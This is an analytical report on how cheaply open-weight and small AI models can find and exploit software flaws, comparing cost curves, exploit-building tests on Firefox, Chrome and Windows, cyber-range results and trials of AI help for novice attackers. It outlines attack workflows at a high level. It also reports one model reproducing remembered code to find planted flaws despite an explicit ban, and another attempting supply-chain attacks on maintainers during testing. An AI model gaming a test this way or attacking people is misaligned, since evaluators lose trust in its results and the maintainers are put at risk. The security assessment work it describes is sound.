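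AISI also compared prices on short tasks, using only those that both models in each pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Because no attempt failed, these are prices per success, but they apply only to tasks that the cheaper model solves reliably.

Harder work costs far more. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, built a working Firefox exploit from a public fix during the patch gap for roughly $1,000, according to an October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. One such exploit would use up the amateur's whole budget, while the professional one level up, with $10,000, could afford about ten.

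Such prices tend to fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked, from April 2024 to late 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests. For the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. If hacking follows the same trend, the $85 run will cost between $8.50 and $17 a year later.

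The same researchers found that the total cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer. The average cost per task on an index of general work tasks also rose, from $0.44 for GLM-5.2 to $0.68 for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker who always wants the best available model may therefore save nothing, even though the cost of last year's level of ability keeps falling.

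### Epoch AI's longer estimate

In October 2026, Epoch AI published its own estimate of the lag in hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's range, which could suggest that open models had begun to fall further behind.

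Open models probably hadn't fallen further behind. AISI measures the lag to the day the open model came out, but Epoch AI seems to have measured it to October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Measured to that date, the lag is about four to five months, much the same as AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. Z.ai held back the weights for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, so anyone who wanted a private copy waited somewhat longer.

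Open models' lag grows every day until the next one arrives, so the measured lag depends on the date chosen. On an index of general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Defenders deciding how long they have should use the lag at release, since that is when attackers get the model.

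The two estimates also use different tests. AISI wrote its own tasks and ranges and ran every model itself. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one score. Epoch AI's score is broader, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. The estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's ranges, according to the research summaries on jc-aiwiki.

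CAISI's own tests, which are a better check, also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. In overall ability, they put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. This open model's shorter lag in hacking suggests that hacking skills are not always the last to spread.

### Open models that fit on one card

These figures cover open models of any size, and the best ones are very large. Amazon Ergo, which Raschka considers the leading American open model, came out on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters. I haven't seen a parameter count for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the table uses its predecessor, Kimi K3. The memory figures cover only the weights, at 4 bits per parameter. The last column is based on a price of $2,500 per 32 GB gaming card, the upper end of the 2025 range.

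| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | 32 GB cards needed | Price of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 35-billion-parameter model | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1 | $2,500 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 | $45,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | $110,000 |

Even for Ergo, the 18 cards alone cost far more than the $10,000 budget of RAND's lone professional, not counting the machines to hold them. Like Kimi K3, Ergo uses only some of its parameters for each token (55 billion in Ergo's case), but it still needs quick access to all of them.

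The best-known estimate of the lag for models that run on a single top gaming graphics card is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that the best of them matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. For instance, Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters and came out in December 2024, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 54% that June. The other tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and which answers people preferred, and none of the tests measured hacking ability.

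That finding is now more than a year old, but scores that Epoch AI published in 2026 allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, with 35 billion parameters, scored about 145 on Epoch's general index in February 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147. This puts the small model ten to twelve months behind, at the long end of the 2025 estimate.

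Given the margin of error on Qwen's score, its lag could be anywhere from about six months to just over a year. The score is for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to 4 bits to run on a gaming card could do worse. Over the first five months of 2026, the best open models of any size were on average four months behind on the same index. Limiting the model to a single card therefore seems to add about half a year to the lag.

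If hacking ability reached small models at the same rate, a model as good as Mythos Preview would fit on a gaming graphics card by about spring 2027. Memory doesn't rule this out, because a model can get better at hacking without needing a bigger machine. According to noze, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all of the improvement from further training. But the 2027 date is based on general scores, which probably make small models look closer to the frontier than they would be in a long attack.

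### Why general scores flatter small models

Epoch AI itself warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Even a very large open model can look better on some tests than on others. These are CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer closed model than Opus 4.6:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
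| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 91% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39% | 48% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42% | 61% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21% | 38% |

These two models score about the same on the science questions, which Epoch AI also used for its estimate of one-card models. This is partly because both are near the top of that test and have little room to differ. The gap is large on PortBench, which is private, so developers can't have trained on it.

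Long attacks also punish small weaknesses. If a model gets each step right with probability *r*, and one mistake ends the attack, then

chance of finishing 32 steps = *r*³²

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the whole task 72% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 19% of the time. On a test of separate questions, the same two models would score four points apart. These completion rates are too low for real agents, which can retry a failed step, but retrying only helps if the model detects its mistake and keeps track of what it was doing.

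GLM-5.2 seems to have had trouble completing long challenges. The security company Irregular gave it a set of them, and it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but solved none, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed models. Its author, Jack Clark, is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, though the results from The Last Ones are consistent with this view.

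Long attacks are also harder to run on a gaming card because they need more working memory. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues let the text grow to 130,000 tokens before replacing the older parts with a summary. At Epoch AI's rate for a 20-billion-parameter model, holding that much text would take over 100 GB without memory-saving techniques. An attacker using a card with little memory can summarise more often, but each summary may omit a password or other detail that the attack needs later.

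### Which limit binds

Attackers who insist on owning their hardware are limited most by the capability of the models it can run. In early 2026, models that fit on one gaming card were ten to twelve months behind frontier models on general tests and probably further behind in long attacks.

Attackers can rent GPUs if their own card is too small. If data-centre GPUs rented for $5 an hour each (an assumed price), an eight-GPU server for Kimi K3 would cost $40 an hour. RAND's amateur could afford 25 hours and the professional a little over ten days. The renter must also get a huge model working across eight GPUs, which is beyond most beginners. Money and skill therefore both matter again for an attacker who wants to use a leading open model without a model provider reading the requests.

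Using a hosted model avoids both problems. The host spreads the cost of the server over many customers, which helps to explain how a run with GLM-5.2 can cost $46. Supply is not a constraint either. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A full run on The Last Ones would use one part in 400,000 of that.

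Most low-resource attackers are therefore limited mainly by which models a host will let them use, and for what. Such limits are weak for open models, because any company with the hardware can offer them, and a customer banned by one host can try another. Someone banned from a closed model has far fewer alternatives, so access rules matter most for abilities that open models haven't matched yet. In hacking, those abilities amount to roughly the last four to seven months of progress.

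## What cheap and open models can do beside the strongest ones

AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag is an average over different kinds of work, and open models are much closer to the frontier at some kinds than at others. The easiest task is recognising a flaw in a short piece of code already picked out for the model. Finding the flaw among millions of lines is harder, and building a working exploit is harder still. By spring 2026 even very cheap models could recognise some serious flaws, and they could find a few with a well-designed system around them. Open models seem to have been unable to build complete exploits for well-defended software until GLM-5.3 came out in August.

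### Recognising a flaw

Anthropic's main example in April of what Mythos Preview could do was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The model had found the flaw and built an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine. Fort cut out the function that contained the flaw, explained where its data came from, and asked eight small or open models to assess it. Each model got a single question and no tools, and all eight found the flaw.

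The smallest of the eight models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which fits on a 24 GB gaming graphics card. It calculated how much data the buffer could hold before overflowing and rated the flaw critical. At least two of the other seven would fit on a 32 GB card.

The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic found in OpenBSD, a system related to FreeBSD, was a harder test because it depends on a subtle arithmetic error. Only gpt-oss-120B explained all of it, while Moonshot's older Kimi K2 explained part. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had judged the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, but it called this code "robust". The rankings changed so much from task to task that Fort doubts there is a single best model for security work.

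Models that call all code dangerous would also score eight out of eight. After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20B the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They were right in all 18 runs on the flawed code but in only six of 18 on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120B was right every time. Three of the models reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their verdicts gave no information about whether the flaw was there.

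Fort suspects that his prompt biased the models towards finding a flaw. The original result is still some evidence of skill, since the models got the details of the flaw right and didn't just report that one existed. But most of the small models could only describe a real flaw correctly, not tell flawed code from sound code.

### Finding a flaw in a large codebase

Fort had also told the models where to look. This was a serious objection, because finding the right function in an entire operating system is a large part of the job, so he ran a second experiment to answer it. *System Over Model* describes a deliberately crude scanner that shows a cheap model every source file in turn, with no agent choosing which files to examine. A cheap model then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds.

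He ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. He used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. After ten hours, hundreds of findings remained after the review. Fort's team ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, with the help of coding assistants.

Several of the bugs were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and accepted a fix, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. The model fees came to less than $100, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models.

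The rounds of review also removed most of the false alarms, though a stricter review throws out more real flaws too. Fort ran six models three times each on the whole file that contained Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and after the flaw was fixed, they raised no false alarm in 17 of 18. When given only the function, gpt-oss-20B had always found the real flaw but had also raised a false alarm every time. In these runs it raised no false alarms, but it missed the real flaw in one run out of three.

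False alarms matter more in a search than in a quiz, because sound files vastly outnumber flawed ones:

share of alarms that are real = flawed files flagged ÷ (flawed files flagged + sound files flagged)

Suppose that 20 of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a model flags half of those and 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, and 1% is an optimistic false-alarm rate. Even so, the model would flag about 360 files, only ten of which had a serious flaw. An expert can check all of them in a few days, but a beginner has no way to tell which ten to pursue.

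Real projects have had worse ratios. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym, a widely used security test, reported 759 crashes that yielded nine confirmed new flaws after manual checking, or about one for every 84 crashes.

A model that can build exploits largely avoids this problem, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. So a model that is weak at exploiting flaws is also worse at finding them, at least for a user who can't check its findings.

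Fort tested his scanner on flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. He reports that it reliably detected only a handful and that he chose the easiest as his published example. Some were missed by every model, and more readings wouldn't help with those.

The $100 also leaves out the work of the security specialists who wrote the prompts, ranked the findings, did the final review and dealt with the maintainers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that AISLE, which sells this kind of expertise, claimed in June to be outperforming Mythos in several tests. I'd give that claim little weight and the FreeBSD scan rather more, because Fort published the scanner and examples of its output, and FreeBSD's maintainers had no stake in his being right.

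Larger open models are probably better at finding flaws, though it is hard to tell by how much. In tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, said that the next version, GLM-5.3, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, some of them about 40 years old, and rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high in severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are Z.ai's figures for its own product, and it is not yet clear how many of the flaws the projects' maintainers will accept.

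Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than that of Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw, given a description of the flaw. It doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, though people often describe it that way.

GLM-5.3's memory of open-source code is another reason for caution. The company Irregular hid flaws in such code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered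 code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

A model that remembers a program's original code can find a planted flaw by spotting what changed. It can't do this with a flaw that was there from the start, because there is no clean version to remember. High scores on planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence that a model can find new ones. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so this isn't a reason to mark down open models in particular. Fort's FreeBSD results are less affected by this problem because the flaw was in the original code.

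### Building an exploit

Fort described FreeBSD's defences to his small models, and all those he asked about exploitation gave sensible accounts of how an attack might work. He then added an obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of the models found Mythos Preview's solution, though several proposed others. Nobody ran any of these plans, and exploit plans often fail in practice, so the answers are evidence that cheap models understand exploits but hardly any evidence that they can build them.

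In July, the UK's AISI and the American CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for a model to exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than the 21% CAISI had measured on its own.

The 32% includes credit that ExploitBench gives for partial progress, such as making the engine crash. Attackers most want full code execution, which means getting the target to run any program they choose. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. A model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty, so Kimi K3's true success rate was probably below 7%.

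Yet the same model got through The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. The two results are consistent because getting through a weakly defended network takes persistence and planning more than the new exploits needed against a hardened browser. Low-resource attackers mostly look for weak networks, so the range may be the more relevant test for them.

Kimi K3 wasn't reliable there. It finished one attempt in ten, while the best publicly released closed models finished six or seven in ten. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. If its successful run counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged about 15, less than halfway. With so few attempts, its real success rate is very uncertain and could be below 1% or above 40%.

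The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the assessment compares what the models are capable of. With the safeguards on, an ordinary customer would get less from the closed models. The assessment was also preliminary and included only one test of exploit-building.

Four weeks after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to practise security tasks in controlled environments. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart in April. Abdullahi (2026) reported the comparison under the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

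Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models, so a finding that a rival's open model is dangerous serves its interests. But in reporting it, Anthropic also admits that its own restricted model had stopped being exceptional within five months, which is bad for its marketing.

Results were more modest in Irregular's tests of long attacks. The 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, moving between machines and writing and repairing its own scripts. GLM-5.2 had solved none of Irregular's long challenges. Irregular called GLM-5.3's result its strongest from an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the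 leading models.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on average and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. The figure for GLM-5.3 counts the three scenarios it solved at least once. Its average would be 23% if it had solved those three every time, and was probably well below that.

GLM-5.3 is open but large. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the release of a 320-billion-parameter model, and even that would need 160 GB for its weights at 4 bits, or five 32 GB gaming cards. All the good evidence that open models can build exploits comes from large models like these. There is evidence that models that fit on one card can recognise flaws, and find some with expert help, but no comparable evidence that they can build exploits.

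### From a public fix to a working attack

The most striking result for GLM-5.3 came from an experiment on the patch gap in the Firefox browser, the period after Mozilla publishes a security fix in the source code and before it ships the fix to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether an open model could exploit that gap. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

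KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 exploited all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public on each version's release day. After an initial instruction, the model received no further help and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The answers can't have been in its training data, because the fixes were published after the model was released.

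Rodriguez and colleagues' experts estimated that the same stage of a major attack takes about five months of work, but the two jobs differ too much to treat the gap as time saved.

However, the $1,000 covers only the next attack once somebody has a working set-up, so it would apply to beginners only if somebody shared the set-up with them. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic offline copy of the environment and finding out what worked. Spread over six versions, that comes to about $17,000 each, beyond the budget of even RAND's lone professional. A criminal could skip some of the precautions that researchers take, but would still have to get the set-up working.

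The six successes weren't independent either. Exploiting a flaw with a published fix wasn't enough to get past Firefox's other protections, so every attack on the most recent versions also used the same second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159. Future attacks of this kind should be harder until a model finds another. But GLM-5.3 apparently found the second flaw itself. That would mean an open model discovered and used a zero-day in a well-maintained browser, which Anthropic had presented in April as something only its best model could do.

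Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and they failed. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The failure is weak evidence of what open models will be able to do, but fairly strong evidence of what low-resource attackers can do in October 2026, because $100,000 is ten times the professional's budget and a hundred times the amateur's.

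A report from a month earlier seems to contradict Epoch AI's result. According to a September 2026 article in Le Fil IA, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Le Fil IA is a French site whose articles are written by AI agents, and it was summarising another outlet, so some details may be wrong. Both results could be true if Anthropic gave the model known flaws to work with, as ExploitBench does. Epoch AI asked for an attack on the current release, using flaws that the model had to pick out for itself. Until the two set-ups have been compared closely, $20.40 shouldn't be taken as the price of breaking into an up-to-date Chrome.

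Anthropic had studied the same problem in June with its own models. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, one at a time, with three attempts at each. A model first had to crash the unpatched engine, which showed that it had located the flaw, and then turn the crash into an exploit.

Mythos Preview caused crashes for 14 of the fixes and built exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's generally available models in the test, caused 11 crashes but built only two exploits. The gap between the models was modest for locating flaws but large for exploiting them, as in Fort's results. Mythos Preview was also more dependable, which matters to anyone on a small budget because they pay for failed attempts too. In a longer trial with 50 attempts at each fix, it caused a crash every time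 for seven of the 18 fixes, while Opus 4.8 did so for one.

The researchers repeated the exercise on 21 flaws in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs before and after each repair. Mythos Preview caused crashes for 18 flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It was the only model to build complete exploits, producing eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft, which bases its ratings on what human researchers can do, had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes for 13 of those.

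| Experiment | Model | What the model started with | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | GLM-5.3 (open) | The current release and all public information | Reading a visitor's file through the complete browser | 6 of 6 releases |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Mythos Preview (restricted) | One security fix at a time | Running its own code in the script engine, outside the browser | 8 of 18 fixes |
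| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Mythos Preview (restricted) | The program before and after one repair | Going from an ordinary account to full control | 8 of 21 flaws |

The success rates can't be compared directly. GLM-5.3 could choose the fix that looked most promising and needed only one to work, while Mythos Preview had to deal with every fix on the list. In other ways GLM-5.3 had the harder task, because Xiao and colleagues told their models which changes were security fixes and tested the engine without the rest of the browser's protections. The limits on each model also differed. GLM-5.3 had up to two days per release, while each of Mythos Preview's attempts on Firefox stopped at three million tokens. The results show that by October an open model could do a job that in June had seemed to require a restricted one, though they don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model.

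Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". Their experiments support the time and cost but not the claim about expertise, because Anthropic's security researchers built the test environment, prepared the materials and checked the results. The researchers note that a real attack also requires finding victims, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection. The Windows exploits only help someone who already has an account on the machine.

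In any case, defenders now have less time to get fixes to users. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a sample that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour, 18 days before users would have received the fix for that flaw. Mozilla and Google have since moved to weekly releases, but an attack that takes two days to build could still be useful for up to five days before the next release, and for longer against people who delay restarting their browsers.

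### Where the strongest models stand

Open models have been catching up, but the strongest models keep improving. By the time GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same test and produced no complete exploit. A perfect score means that ExploitBench can no longer separate the best models, so evaluators need harder tests.

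AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with advice from the NCSC on the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks the route through that range that its designers left on purpose, so a model has to discover a way in that the designers didn't know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models got through in every completed run, without human help.

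Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, had not succeeded, though AISI thinks it might have with more time or different prompts. The ability thus went from absent to dependable within months, and the newer Astra model then cut the price by more than half. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network and built their own tools to test them, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

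At $168 each, RAND's amateur could pay for five such break-ins. The obstacle would be access to the models, because AISI tested them with their safeguards off, and that version isn't on sale to the public.

A misconfiguration in the range also gave the models more help than AISI intended. They started with access to some internal systems, much like an attacker who already had a foothold, though they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services. Nobody was monitoring it, so AISI can't tell whether the models would have escaped notice on a live network. It plans to test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately.

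The strongest models still have limits. On another of Irregular's benchmarks, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none at the highest level.

AISI has so far tried only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. GLM-5.3 would probably fail, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed and was ahead of it on Irregular's long attacks. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them would match it between January and April 2027. AISI has warned against using the lag to predict sudden jumps, but GLM-5.3 came close to repeating Mythos Preview's jump in exploit-building a little over four months later.

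## Whether AI helps people who lack the skill

Specialists set up and supervised the tests in which GLM-5.3 and the Astra models did well. A beginner who doesn't know what to ask or what to do with the answer might get much less out of the same models. Some people in the security industry expect the opposite. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vakaris Noreika of the cybersecurity company Nord Security says AI gives novices the bigger advantage because they start from nothing.

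Noreika offers no measurements. To test his claim, researchers have to take similar people, give AI to some of them and compare the results. RAND did this in a trial that AISI commissioned.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly assigned half of them to have access to AI, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled and motivated at the start. Participants ranged from novices to people with a technical background, which in a few cases included some cybersecurity.

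The participants worked on three attack chains, each a complete attack broken into a series of questions. The tasks included operating across a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and using vulnerabilities. Those with AI used leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

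AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant.

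The speed figures are particularly hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, those people were probably slow, and their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

### What "not significant" means with 157 people

A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. RAND's estimates for whole chains were generally not significant, which can happen when AI has no effect or when the trial is too small to distinguish a real effect from chance.

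The size of the trial matters a lot here. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ finish the task,

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Suppose half of RAND's participants were novices, 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 48% of those with AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 30% of those without. Only the 18-point gap comes from the trial, and the other numbers are invented. The margin of error would be 21 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anything from −3 to +39 points. That range includes both no effect and an effect that would more than double the number of novices who succeed.

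On the same assumptions, a trial of this size would detect a true uplift of 18 points less than 40% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, RAND would have needed about 220 novices, more than the total number of people in the trial.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. The 13-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

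The results from the harder chains are more informative, even though they also showed no significant uplift. If none of 78 people with AI finish a chain, the true success rate is very likely below 4%. A few of RAND's participants may have finished, which would raise that limit somewhat, but the trial still makes it unlikely that 2025 chatbots let most people carry out difficult attacks in the time available. A low success rate could still matter, since 4% of a thousand would-be attackers is 40 people.

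### Getting started and carrying on

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people throughout the attack. They think AI gave novices some of the basic skills they lacked, the motivation to keep going, or both.

Help with only the first step does little for the whole attack. For example, if a novice has a 60% chance of getting past each question in a chain of five, the novice finishes about 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 90% on the first question alone, that rises to 12%. If AI raises it to 90% on every question, the novice finishes 59% of the time.

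By helping beginners get started, AI could still increase the number of attackers. Many people who might have given up within an hour would get far enough to become interested, and outside a trial they could keep learning, ask others for help or choose an easier target. RAND advises company security teams to expect more persistent attackers, and recommends that future studies focus on the steps where most people get stuck.

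Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much people gained from models with safeguards on. A model that refused nothing might have helped them more, but refusals cannot explain why people without AI also failed the harder chains.

### What security competitions add

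Competitions involve many more people than RAND's trial but provide less reliable comparisons. In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors attack prepared systems or solve security puzzles, and prove each success by recovering a hidden piece of text.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges that the company held in November 2025. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that used no AI. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

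Weaker teams apparently gained the most, which seems to support Noreika, but the teams chose whether to use AI. People who could connect an agent to a contest in 2025 were probably not beginners, whereas the 958 other teams may have included many people who joined only out of curiosity. A low-ranked AI team could easily have known more than a low-ranked team without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but "controlled" overstates it, because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Hack The Box also sells training, which its report advises companies to invest in.

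Carnegie Mellon University has better data on beginners, because many students enter its picoCTF contest with no record on the platform. In 2026 the contest had 14,286 participants. Kearns, Jones and colleagues found in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) that nearly half of the active first-timers solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Among US middle and high school teams, the share rose from about one in five in 2025 to half in 2026.

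Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, but they infer this from how suddenly the results changed and could not see which competitors used it. Even if they are right, the data do not show which students learned from an AI model and which had it solve the problem for them. Among people who competed in more than one year, 84% improved their rank if their second contest came before AI tools were widely available, compared with 41% if it came after 2023. Rank is relative, so a competitor's skill can improve while their rank falls if others improve faster.

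### What beginners do with the help

Two smaller studies looked at how people used the AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The researchers provided a chat assistant based on three Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages from the 38 people who used it.

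Of the competitors with little experience of either security or AI, 85% solved at most one challenge. Of those who knew little about security but had experience with AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge.

Tang and colleagues' measure of AI skill weakens that conclusion. They asked people how many security challenges they had already solved with AI and counted more than five as high, so everyone in the high group had experience solving such challenges, whatever security knowledge they reported. The groups were also small. For example, only three people had at least intermediate security knowledge but little experience with AI. The study had no comparison group without access to the assistant, and they do not claim that their numbers apply to other people.

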